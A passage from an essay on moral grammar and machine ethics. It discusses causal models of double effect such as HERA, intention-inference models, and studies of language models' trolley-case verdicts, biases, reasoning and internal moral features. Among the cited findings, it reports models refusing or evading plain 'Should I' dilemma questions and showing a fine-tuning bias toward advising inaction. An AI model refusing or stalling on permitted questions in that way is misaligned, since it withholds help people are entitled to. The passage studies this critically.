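This is easy to do by hand. Lindner and colleagues model Switch but not Loop, and their model of Switch goes straight from throwing the switch to the death. The table adds the collision as a separate step so that readers can compare Switch with Loop.

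| | Switch | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| The train hits the man if | the agent throws the switch | the agent throws the switch |
| The man dies if | the train hits him | the train hits him |
| The five survive if | the agent throws the switch | the train hits the man |
| Result of setting "the man dies" to false | The five survive | The five survive |
| Result of setting "the train hits the man" to false | The five survive | The five die |

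In Switch, the five would still survive if we deleted either the collision or the death, so both harms are side effects. In Loop, the collision is a means of saving the five, but the death is not.

HERA's verdict on Loop therefore depends on the values the programmer assigns. If only the death has a negative value, no bad consequence is a means, and the program permits Ned to turn the train. If the collision also has a negative value, the program forbids turning the train. Footbridge has the same equations as Loop, with a push instead of a switch, so if only the death has a negative value, the program will also permit Frank to push the man, as Mikhail's model would without its rule against battery. A programmer could also merge the collision and the death into a single variable, "the train kills the man", and the program would then forbid the act in both cases.

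Lindner and colleagues tried two other dilemmas. In one, a care robot wants the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. Without that belief he would stay unhealthy, so the principle of double effect forbids the lie, although HERA's utilitarian principle permits it.

In the other dilemma, a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. Double effect permits the throw here because HERA treats an action as the cause of a death only if the person would otherwise have lived, and this person would have drowned anyway. Mikhail handles Foot's similar case of the man stuck in the cave by asking what the victim would consent to. HERA does not require consent, which seems too permissive. If death is the only harm in the diagram,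 the same reasoning would let a surgeon kill a dying patient for his organs. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but do not use them.

Unlike most people who judge trolley cases, HERA can explain its verdicts. The program records which condition an action has failed, so the researchers' robot, IMMANUEL, can tell someone that a lie is wrong because it uses a bad means. Later versions offer more principles, including one against instrumental harm and one based on Kant, according to *Machine Ethics Part II*, a set of course slides from the University of Edinburgh.

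### Working out what the agent intends

In HERA the programmer lists the agent's intentions, which an observer usually has to guess. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each hit a dog to avoid a person. The systems have the same options and put the same values on the outcomes, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Double effect forbids only that system's action, but an observer couldn't tell from the collision itself which system had the intention.

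*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that infers intentions from choices. Its causal diagram includes the agent's decisions and how much the agent values each outcome. The model assumes that the agent chooses the plan with the best expected result. It then removes parts of the diagram, calculates whether the agent would still have chosen the same plan, and treats whatever the choice depended on as intended.

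In Switch, Denise would still throw the switch if nobody were on the side track, so she does not intend to hit the man. Throwing a switch takes a little effort, and she would not bother if the five were not there, so she does intend to save them. In Loop, Ned would throw the switch only if the train were going to hit the man, but he would still throw it if the man were going to survive the collision. He therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. The HERA test gives the same result.

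Working with whole plans also helps when an act makes sense only because of what comes next. Suppose one person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and a second switch can send the train from the side track onto an empty spur. Turning the train towards the five looks terrible on its own, but the model treats throwing the second switch as part of the agent's intention, and so counts no deaths.

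An observer doesn't know what the agent values, so the model starts with probabilities. It assumes a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. If the agent doesn't, it assumes a 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. This quantifies the assumption in Mikhail's model that agents mean well unless there is evidence otherwise. The model then revises these probabilities based on what the agent does. If Hank turns a train away from one stranger and towards two, it is hard to think of a good reason, and the model infers that he probably meant to kill them. If the one person is his brother, the model instead infers that he puts his family first.

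The model's verdicts come in degrees, which Mikhail's do not. It combines a score for intention with a score for lives saved:

permissibility = 0.8 × I + 0.2 × L

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p)))

L = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3n))

Here p is the probability that the agent meant to harm someone, and n is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. If Denise saves five and kills one, n is 4 and L is 0.77. If an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that she meant harm, I is 0.85 and the permissibility is 0.84. At 50%, I falls to 0.20 and the permissibility to 0.31.

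Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the answers of 100 people to 11 versions of Switch, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on the tracks. The correlation was an impressive 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the model's five adjustable parameters were fitted to these same answers, so the correlation doesn't measure how well it would predict new ones. A version with three parameters reached 0.95. All 11 cases used the same track layout, in which the death is always a side effect unless the agent is malicious. The experiment therefore tested how people infer motives and count lives, but not how they judge harm as a means.

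For Loop, the researchers predict only that people will find the act less permissible than in Switch, but we can use their formula to calculate a number. If hitting the man counts as intended harm, p is 1 and the permissibility is 0.16. If it does not count, because Ned does not want the man dead, p is as low as it is for Denise and the permissibility is about the same as hers. Neither figure is near the 56% of people who accepted what Ned does in the online study by Hauser and colleagues, though a model that treated the collision as a milder harm than killing might give a figure close to that.

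### From a story to a diagram

Each of these programs starts from a situation that somebody has already analysed. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to engineer the diagrams is a limitation of HERA. Other work in formal machine ethics has a similar starting point. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a method by Dennis and colleagues for proving that a system always selects the most ethical plan available, according to a policy that people have specified. The proof does not cover whether the policy is good or whether the system has understood its situation.

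The choice of diagram can determine the verdict. Suppose Ruth tells her friend Carla that Carla's boyfriend is cheating on her, hoping that Carla will leave him. Carla is badly hurt and leaves. On one description, Carla leaves because of what she now knows, and the hurt is another effect of knowing it. If we delete the hurt, she still leaves, so the hurt is a side effect and double effect permits Ruth to tell her. On another description, Carla leaves because she is hurt, and without the hurt she would have put up with him. The hurt is then a means, and double effect forbids Ruth to tell her. Both descriptions are reasonable, and Ruth and Carla may not know which is right.

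Intentions cause the same problem. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone whose raised hand hits a person getting up from her chair. The first person may have meant to hit her, or may have been eager to answer a question. A video might look the same either way.

A language model is an obvious candidate for a moral parser, since it can read a story and write code. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the closest recent example, uses the language model Gemma-4 31B to extract ethical dilemmas from text and write them as logical constraints. The model creates a yes-or-no variable for each important fact, then writes the two competing duties so that, if possible, they contradict each other. A program called Z3 then checks whether all the constraints can be true together. Z3 can establish that the duties conflict as written, but not that the model described the story correctly.

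In other recent work, language models do parts of the parser's job, though seldom the parts that double effect needs. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a language model reduces each scenario to its main action, and the researchers tell it in all five prompts to ignore motives and consequences. It would reduce both Denise's act and Ned's to something like "diverting a train". In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a model describes the consequences of each possible action in at most two sentences. This identifies the effects but not which of them the plan relies on. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), models list up to five morally relevant features of a story, give them weights that add up to 100, and name other information that would be relevant. A moral parser would need to do the last of these in Ruth's case, where the most important fact is missing. *NAEL* (2025) proposes a design for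 a whole agent, in which symbolic reasoning modules interpret the output of neural networks, but it does not offer a way of analysing stories.

Current language models could presumably write correct HERA equations for Ned's story, which states all the causes and has appeared in print many times. Ruth's story is harder because it fits two sets of equations. If a language model simply picked one, the resulting verdict would be correctly derived, but nothing would show that it could easily have been the opposite.

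HERA already has a partial remedy. Lindner and colleagues let a robot hold several diagrams and give each a probability. In their example, the robot starts with no information about whether cakes or deaths are good, and it assigns a 50% probability that double effect permits killing three people. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, that probability drops to 20%. So far the diagrams differ only in how good or bad the outcomes are, and the researchers leave uncertainty about causes and intentions for future work. With that extension, a language model could write both diagrams for Ruth and estimate, say, a 70% chance that Carla would leave because of what she knows. HERA would then assign a 70% probability that Ruth may tell her, and anyone who disagreed could see that the verdict depends on why Carla would leave.

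## What language models' quick moral verdicts track

HERA and similar programs can judge an act only after someone has diagrammed its causes and aims, but a language model needs no diagram. Engineers pretrain it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples and ratings of good answers to make it a chatbot. The ratings and any written guidelines may touch on morality, but nobody builds in an act tree or a definition of battery. The chatbot will still give an immediate verdict on Frank's push. If that verdict depends on whether the man is used as a means, a system can acquire part of a moral grammar from text. But the verdict could instead depend on a shallower feature, such as the word "push".

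### Stories that vary the structure

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and had two experts label the factors in each, such as whether the agent used personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people and compared them with the answers of about a dozen models. People approved more of harm as a side effect than of harm as a means, but no model clearly showed this pattern. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4, like people, approved less when the agent used personal force.

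The larger models had not simply misread the stories. Nie and colleagues checked ten moral stories on which GPT-4 had disagreed with people and found no invented facts in its explanations. An older model, given a few examples, labelled the moral factors in the stories correctly 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So a model may recognise a feature of an act without its verdicts depending on that feature.

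*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses more controlled stories built from causal diagrams. In one diagram, the act causes a harm that leads to the good outcome, while in the other, the act causes the harm and the good outcome separately. The stories also vary in whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else. GPT-4 filled in the details, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but residents will temporarily lose a place they love.

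A hundred people rated ten of these scenarios, all with mild harms, because severe harm can hide the effect of everything else. The differences between their average ratings were:

| Comparison | How permissible was the act? | Did the agent intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | 0.09 lower | 0.19 higher |
| Avoidable harm, compared with harm that would happen anyway | 0.24 lower | 0.33 higher |
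| Acting, compared with failing to prevent | 0.08 higher | No clear difference |

Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end or was avoidable. Fränken and colleagues had expected people to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but they found a small difference in the opposite direction.

This is the best evidence that language models respond to the difference between means and side effects, but it has two weaknesses. First, the wording of the stories signals their structure. Noor's includes the phrase "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities", and a model could react to that without working out what causes what. This may be why GPT-4 showed the effect here and not in the earlier study. Second, Noor's story is a doubtful example of harm as a means. The renovation would go ahead even if the residents did not mind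 losing the park for a few weeks, so by HERA's test their disappointment is a side effect. Telling the two kinds of case apart is a large part of a moral parser's job, but Fränken and colleagues report that GPT-4, which wrote the story, could not do so reliably. They had to generate the two kinds separately, with human supervision.

Avoidability mattered more than twice as much as the means distinction. This somewhat supports Mikhail's suggestion that people judge harm to a doomed victim differently, though nobody in these stories is doomed.

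Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated them on 2026 models. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models distinguish Ned from Oscar in a story that is new to them.

Recent work shows that models and people can reach similar verdicts for different reasons. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then added a detail that tends to change people's minds. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. On average, the models responded most when the detail spelled out the benefits, while the 132 people in a comparison survey responded most when the person at risk was family. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people did.

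### Famous cases test memory

The footbridge dilemma appears many times in a model's training text, along with the usual verdict, the percentages of people who give each answer, and the name of the principle that is supposed to explain them. A model can therefore answer as most people do just by associating the story with its usual answer. Psychologists have a milder form of this problem with human participants. Bago and colleagues excluded people who already knew about trolley dilemmas, but the same rule would exclude every language model.

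In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian. Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked "Should I pull the lever?" without describing the scenario. They put this question and a matching one about Footbridge to two OpenAI models a thousand times each. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never answered yes to the push. o1-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, said yes to the lever 99.2% of the time and to the push 40.1% of the time.

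Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment on four models and varied the prompt. One variation described the case in full, and another kept the name but asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing one person:

| Model | Switch, by name | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible?" | Footbridge, by name | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
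|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's low figure for Switch came mostly from refusals and evasive answers, which Himmelreich attributes to the words "Should I". Once the prompt changed, all four models accepted the sacrifice almost every time. Their answers to Footbridge, except GPT-4o's, depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. It said yes to pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later.

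GPT-4o-mini answered that pushing the man was permissible, but not that the user should push him. These answers are consistent, because an act can be permissible without being obligatory. But the model also answered "Yes" to the lever question when the meanings of "Yes" and "No" were swapped, so its answers may not reflect any view of the act.

These are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five later models on ten dilemmas, reworded without changing their meaning. Each model's verdict stayed the same on at least nine of them, but a model that had memorised its verdicts would also be consistent.

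A better way to detect memory is to keep the words nearly the same and change what they mean. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 short descriptions of acts from earlier studies. Here are three, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini. Negative ratings mean the act was judged wrong.

| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
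|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour gets in | … an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | … food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |

In the beard example, only the man's purpose changes. On an act tree this changes the end, which should turn a purposeful battery into a haircut. People's average rating rose by more than three points, while the model's rose by less than a tenth of a point. The changed sentence looks like a typing error, and a reader who corrected it would rate it as the model did. This explanation is less plausible for the mosquito example.

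GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might well notice the mosquito. The design would work just as well on stronger models, particularly with unpublished pairs. For example, a worker in a flooding mine could block the water with his body in one version and stand in front of a sandbag that blocks it in the other. This pair has the same structure as Loop and Man-in-Front, but no trolley for the model to recognise.

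### A preference for doing nothing

A model might reject the push because it tends to advise against acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, adds that this happened whether or not the action broke a moral rule. This bias therefore differs from the distinction between harming and allowing harm that moral grammarians have in mind. A model with this bias will sometimes advise keeping a rule and sometimes advise breaking one, depending on which requires no action.

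In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could reverse a model's advice, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

Biases toward inaction and toward answering "no" make the usual trolley question a poor test of the means principle. A model could answer "no" to "Should Frank push the man?" because of either bias or because it follows a rule against using people as a means. Neither bias can explain every verdict, since models that reject the push in Footbridge often accept pulling the lever. But to isolate the means principle, researchers need to word each question both ways, so that the same verdict is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and include stories in which doing nothing uses someone as a means.

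The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. The pretrained version had neither bias, nor did a version fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both. The biases therefore probably came from the chatbot fine-tuning, not from the pretraining text.

Other irrelevant details also affect models' verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), unpleasant but irrelevant text made models more likely to break moral rules and to disapprove of other people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional prompts reversed up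 to 20% of verdicts, with smaller effects on more capable models. Calling these effects performance errors, as a moral grammarian would, is harder to justify for models than for people, because nobody has shown that models have a stable underlying competence.

### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Many models now let users turn written reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare quick and considered verdicts from the same system. Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. The models agreed about Switch but disagreed about Footbridge. Reasoning seemed to reduce disagreements like this one slightly, though that result was not statistically reliable.

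Madur also asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its verdict. Reasoning changed the theory more often than the verdict, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. The models chose among six theories but only two verdicts, so the theory could change in more ways. It also varied when Madur repeated the same question. Across three answers, the verdict differed in at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, while the theory differed in between 4 and 22. Much of the extra change may therefore be noise, and it may not show that the models resemble people, whose stated principles often fail to match the ones that produce their verdicts.

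*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of a mismatch. It used 640 stories about which group a self-driving car should save. Models mostly cited duties and fairness when they had to reason before choosing, but mostly cited outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards. An explanation given afterwards cannot have produced the choice. It may still correctly describe what did, but then asking for reasons first must have changed how the models chose. Either way, a model's explanation is weak evidence about its operative principles, just as a person's is. The stories never vary whether a harm is a means, so they cannot show which kind of explanation omits that principle.

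### Adding up good and bad deeds

A moral grammar builds judgments of new cases from familiar parts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested whether models do something similar when they judge people. They repeatedly asked ten leading models which of two people, each described by one of 229 acts, was morally better. From these choices, they scored each act with the Elo method, which is used to rank chess players. They then described 160 people by two acts each and scored them the same way.

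The sum of the two separate scores explained 73% of the variation in the scores for people with two acts. Simple addition does not quite describe the rule, though, because someone with one outstanding virtue and one minor fault scored higher than someone with two minor virtues, even when the sums were nearly equal. The gap averaged 35 points, or about 55% of direct comparisons won on the usual Elo scale, and appeared in all ten models. Five comparisons of this kind divided a group of 25 people, but all ten models preferred the same person in each.

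This is a form of composition, but not the kind that moral grammar needs. A person's two deeds form a list, and Zhang and colleagues put them in random order. In a grammar the arrangement matters, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different meanings even though they use the same words. Ned and Oscar each save five people and kill one, so a judge that scored each deed and added the scores would have to treat them alike. The means principle concerns how the killing is connected to the rescue, which the sum leaves out.

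A test closer to the theory would have a model score the parts of a single act, then score the whole act with those parts connected in different ways. Cutting someone open is bad and curing them is good, but cutting them open *in order to* cure them should score much better than the sum of the two. Nursing a prisoner back to health so that he is fit to be hanged should score much worse than the sum of its parts. If a model's verdicts followed these connections in unfamiliar examples, that would be evidence that it applies rules to structural descriptions. The study of two-act profiles shows only that models combine separate judgments in a regular way.

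### Inside the model

A verdict alone cannot show whether one mechanism or several produced it, as Mallon said of people's verdicts. But researchers can look inside a language model, remove a part and see what changes.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have parts that work only on morality. They studied 14 fairly small open models and concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the point where the model produces the next one. Their method has four steps:

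1. Write two phrases that differ in a word or so, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and follow each with "is morally".
2. Run the model on both and record the output of each head.
3. Copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves.
4. Pick out the ten heads that this search identifies as moral.

They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases. Some concerned morality, and others prudence (such as skipping a safety check), manners (such as interrupting a speaker), taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study had rated the pairs to confirm which standard each involved. If the heads were specific to morality, they should have mattered more for the moral pairs.

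The attention heads did not contribute more to moral judgments than to judgments about other norms. Their share of the total effect was the same for both, a ratio of 1.00. Without the word "morally", the ratio fell to 0.90, so they contributed slightly less to moral judgments. The models clearly relied on these heads. On 400 everyday scenarios from an established test of moral judgment, removing them reduced the difference between a model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

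When the prompt did not contain "morally", the heads also responded about as strongly to phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. They seem to evaluate more generally what is good or bad for people. Liga and colleagues also found that many internal features that look moral respond mainly to the word "morally" and hardly at all to what the phrase describes. A feature identified as moral without tests on other norms may therefore only detect a word.

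This seems at first to conflict with *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which uses moral foundations theory. That theory divides morality into concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 14 models, most of them larger, the study found a separate direction for each concern, meaning a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger the more a text involves that concern. The patterns matched people's labels of Reddit posts, and artificially strengthening one shifted the model's answers in the expected way. The patterns were present after pretraining, and fine-tuning altered some of them.

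The two results fit together if a model represents the subject of a judgment separately from the judgment itself. Liga and colleagues found evidence of both. When they asked their models what kind of matter a phrase involved, the most probable answer agreed with the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. They also removed the pattern that carries this information from eight models, and in seven this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%. So the heads that evaluate conduct are shared, and information that the matter is a moral one has a small separate influence.

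*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) offers more support for a specifically moral component. The patterns it identifies for six moral concerns partly overlap, and they overlap more than the patterns for a matching set of non-moral concepts. Other norms may be a stricter comparison, though, because etiquette also involves approval and disapproval. The paper found that a model's internal response to a dilemma could be partly reconstructed from its responses to the two conflicting concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict.

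A model's internal activity can also reflect the surface wording of a dilemma. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one small model 15 versions of Switch that differed only in the device for diverting the trolley. Some of the most active units responded to words about the device. The researchers observed the model without changing anything inside it, so their results do not show that these words affected the verdict.

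None of this work looks for an act tree. Comforting and mocking a child differ in whether the act is good, not in whether a harm is a means. Researchers could use the same copying method on pairs such as Loop and Man-in-Front. If some component represented the difference between means and side effect, and copying it from one story to the other changed the verdict, the model would be applying the principle. That would be the internal evidence Mallon asked for, which is much easier to get from a machine than from a brain.

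### What learning from text shows about innateness

Yu and colleagues conclude that distinct moral concerns can emerge from the statistical patterns of language alone. If a network with no built-in moral principles learns the ones people use, text must contain enough evidence for some learner to learn them, which weakens the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus.

So far, models' quick verdicts have tracked broad moral categories and the difference between good and bad conduct, which nativists never thought especially hard to learn. The difficult case is a principle that adults follow but cannot state, such as the one about means. The evidence that models follow this principle comes from two old systems and from stories that used the phrase "As a means to".

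Even a clear success by a language model would leave open how children learn moral rules, because the model's training text contains vastly more language than any child hears and includes philosophers' own statements of double effect. A nativist might add that people with an innate moral grammar wrote all this text, but the adults who raise a child would have that grammar too, so this doesn't distinguish models from children. The relevant differences are how much evidence each learner gets and whether it states the rule outright.

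Fine-tuning further complicates the comparison with children. A pretrained model has learned only from text, but a chatbot has also had its answers corrected many times by human raters. Children are corrected too, mostly about things they have just done. The Llama experiment shows that corrections can add a moral bias that the text did not produce, so a study of what text teaches should use pretrained models. May's proposed test, which would give a model only the evidence a child gets, would settle more than any result from a commercial chatbot.

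If a model never learned to distinguish means from side effects, that failure would be just as hard to interpret. The cause might be that it lacked an innate moral principle, or that it had never acted, wanted anything or seen a plan go wrong. Railton's point that babies learn about goals by watching people suggests that some of the missing evidence would not be in text.

In the study of two-act profiles, the ten models tended to depart from simple addition on the same profiles, with an average correlation of 0.57, even though they came from nine companies. This agreement doesn't imply that they share innate moral principles, since they learned from overlapping text and their makers designed and trained them in similar ways. Likewise, a shared pattern of judgment among people doesn't by itself show that they share innate principles.

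## Does a moral grammar undo the split between intuition and principle?

The simplest hybrid machine takes its quick verdicts from a learned model and its principles from a written list. If people's quick verdicts already follow principles, as moral grammarians claim, this design seems to copy a mistaken picture of the mind. The objection goes like this:

1. Designers of hybrid machines treat the learned part as intuition without principles, and put all the principles in the written part.
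2. The learned part copies people's quick verdicts.
3. People's quick verdicts come from unconscious principles that apply to structural descriptions.
4. Anything that copies those verdicts well must contain the principles too.
5. So both parts of the machine contain principles, and it is a mistake to divide it into intuition and principle.

Engineers can build such a machine without believing that its learned part lacks principles. They may only think that nobody can read those principles, which is a good reason to want a list that people can read.

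The learned part also copies people's quick verdicts only roughly. It learns from the answers that particular people gave to short descriptions, and fine-tuning can then add tendencies that people lack or have only weakly, such as chatbots' preference for doing nothing.

Part of the claim about human verdicts is well supported. People seem to analyse an act into causes, aims and effects before they judge it, and Greene's theory of the myopic module assumes this too. But the means principle has only a small effect in most stories without physical contact, while personal force, which is not in Mikhail's rules, has a clear effect. So if principles do produce quick verdicts, they differ somewhat from Mikhail's.

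The weakest step is the inference that a system that copies the verdicts also contains the principles, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Even if that inference were sound, a written list of principles could still be useful, just as countries write laws against theft although most citizens know it is wrong.

### Four contrasts

The objection is hard to assess because "intuition" and "principle" run together four contrasts:

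| Contrast | What it concerns | Does a moral grammar remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow | Whether someone deliberates before reaching a verdict | No. People can still think again and change their minds |
| Unconscious and stated | Whether someone can put the principle into words | No. The theory depends on the difference between operative and express principles |
| Learned and written | How a principle got into a machine | No. The theory is about people, and nobody wrote their principles into them |
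| Unstructured and rule-governed | Whether a verdict depends on rules about how the parts of an act are related | Yes. It makes people's quick verdicts rule-governed |

A process can be fast, unconscious or unstructured without being all three, although early dual-process theory encouraged people to group these properties together. A fluent speaker's sense of grammar is fast and unconscious but rule-governed. A pocket calculator is fast and applies rules that an engineer wrote. A wine judge may deliberate for an hour and still be unable to explain the verdict.

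Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, draw a further distinction between behaviour that rules govern and behaviour that follows rules. Rules govern how a rock falls, but the rock cannot make a mistake, whereas someone working out a restaurant tip is following a rule and can. They add that rules can partly govern a person's behaviour even if the person has no access to them. Moral grammarians explain some verdicts as performance errors, so they need the unconscious rules to be more like the tipping rule, which a person can get wrong.

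If moral grammarians are right, designers should stop assuming that a model trained to make moral judgments relies only on vague associations. They should test whether its verdicts change when the structure of an act changes. They could still keep their written list of principles.

### How a network can conform to a rule it does not store

Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it helps explain what a machine that has learned to make moral judgements might contain. Suppose three children are asked for 7 times 8, and all answer 56. One has memorised the tables, one adds up eight sevens, and one uses a calculator. They compute the same function by different procedures, and none of them consults a definition of multiplication. Asking them for 17 times 23 without the calculator can identify the child who memorised the tables, because that product is not in them.

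Training a network on moral verdicts is similar. An engineer's program gives the network a description of an act, compares its verdict with people's, and slightly adjusts a huge number of internal settings to reduce the difference. Nobody enters a sentence about means and side effects, and no single setting needs to represent one. But if people's verdicts depend on whether a harm is a means or a side effect, the adjustments will favour any procedure whose output also depends on that.

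The network could do this by remembering similar stories, by reacting to words such as "push", or by working out whether the plan would succeed without the victim. Each procedure can give the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. They may disagree about a new story in which the agent beckons a man into the path of a lorry to stop it, because the story is unfamiliar and nobody pushes anyone.

Even a network that worked out whether the plan needed the victim would not have to store the means principle as a statement. So asking whether the learned part "contains" principles raises at least two questions. The first is whether its verdicts conform to a principle across a wide range of cases, which researchers can test from its outputs. The second is whether its procedure has anything to do with the principle, which is harder to find out and requires either carefully chosen new cases or experiments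 inside the model.

A written list has the opposite problem. It stores the principle as a statement, but judging a case requires a procedure that applies the statement.

### What a written veto needs

Suppose a hybrid machine has a judge that has learned the majority's verdicts, and one written rule: never harm someone as a means. The machine forbids any act that breaks the rule, whatever the judge's verdict. Here is how it handles three trolley cases, using the approval figures from the online study by Hauser and colleagues:

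| Case | Learned judge | Is the harm a means? | Does the veto apply? | Machine's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permissible (89% of people accept) | No | No | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Forbidden (11% accept) | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Loop | Permissible (56% accept) | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

The veto changes the verdict only in Loop. In Footbridge it agrees with the judge, so testing the machine on Switch and Footbridge would not show whether the veto works. In Loop it overrules a small majority of people in a case where philosophers also disagree. Whether that is a correction or a mistake depends on whether the principle is right, which can't be determined from the verdicts the judge learned from.

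Somebody or something also has to fill in the third column. The rule gives no method for recognising a harm, identifying the agent's goal, or telling whether the harm is a means to that goal. Seo and Thorson point out that even a rule about paying in a shop applies only after a person has recognised that they are in a shop, and that most of this recognition happens without their noticing.

As in HERA, the answer also depends on what counts as the harm. If the labelling procedure counts only deaths as harm, it will label the harm a side effect in all three cases, so the veto will never apply. The machine would still forbid Frank's push, but only because the judge forbids it.

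Someone could label each case by hand, as HERA's programmers do when they draw its diagrams. But a machine that must handle any story people type in needs a moral parser, which at present means a learned model. The learned part would then supply both the verdict and the input to the veto meant to check that verdict.

### A thousand cases

Suppose the machine judges 1,000 cases, 200 of which involve harm as a means, and the parser mislabels 10% of the cases in each group.

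| | Harm as a means | No harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Veto applies | 180 | 80 (false vetoes) |
| Veto does not apply | 20 (missed) | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The machine issues 260 vetoes, and 80 of them, nearly a third, are false. If it refers all 260 cases to a person instead of forbidding the acts, the person can overturn the 80 false vetoes but won't see the 20 cases the parser missed.

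The share of vetoes that are false depends heavily on how common harm as a means is. In everyday requests it is probably much rarer than one case in five. If it occurred in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, the same parser would issue 18 correct vetoes and 98 false ones. With 200 cases of harm as a means, a parser that got only 1% of labels wrong would issue 198 correct vetoes and 8 false ones. But one older language model labelled the moral factors in stories correctly only 71% of the time. At that rate, a parser would issue 142 correct vetoes and 232 false ones for the same 200 cases of harm as a means among 1,000.

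These figures don't show how often the veto improves on the judge. Suppose the judge alone would wrongly permit 40 of the 200 acts that use harm as a means. If the parser's mistakes are independent of the judge's, the parser will mislabel about four of those 40, and the veto will catch the other 36. But the judge and the parser may be the same model, or may have learned from the same text, and a story that misleads one would then probably mislead the other. In the worst case, all 20 acts the parser mislabels are among the judge's 40 mistakes, and the veto catches only 20. So a written rule corrects fewer of a learned judge's mistakes when the parser tends to mislabel the same cases.

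### Delphi and rules that vote

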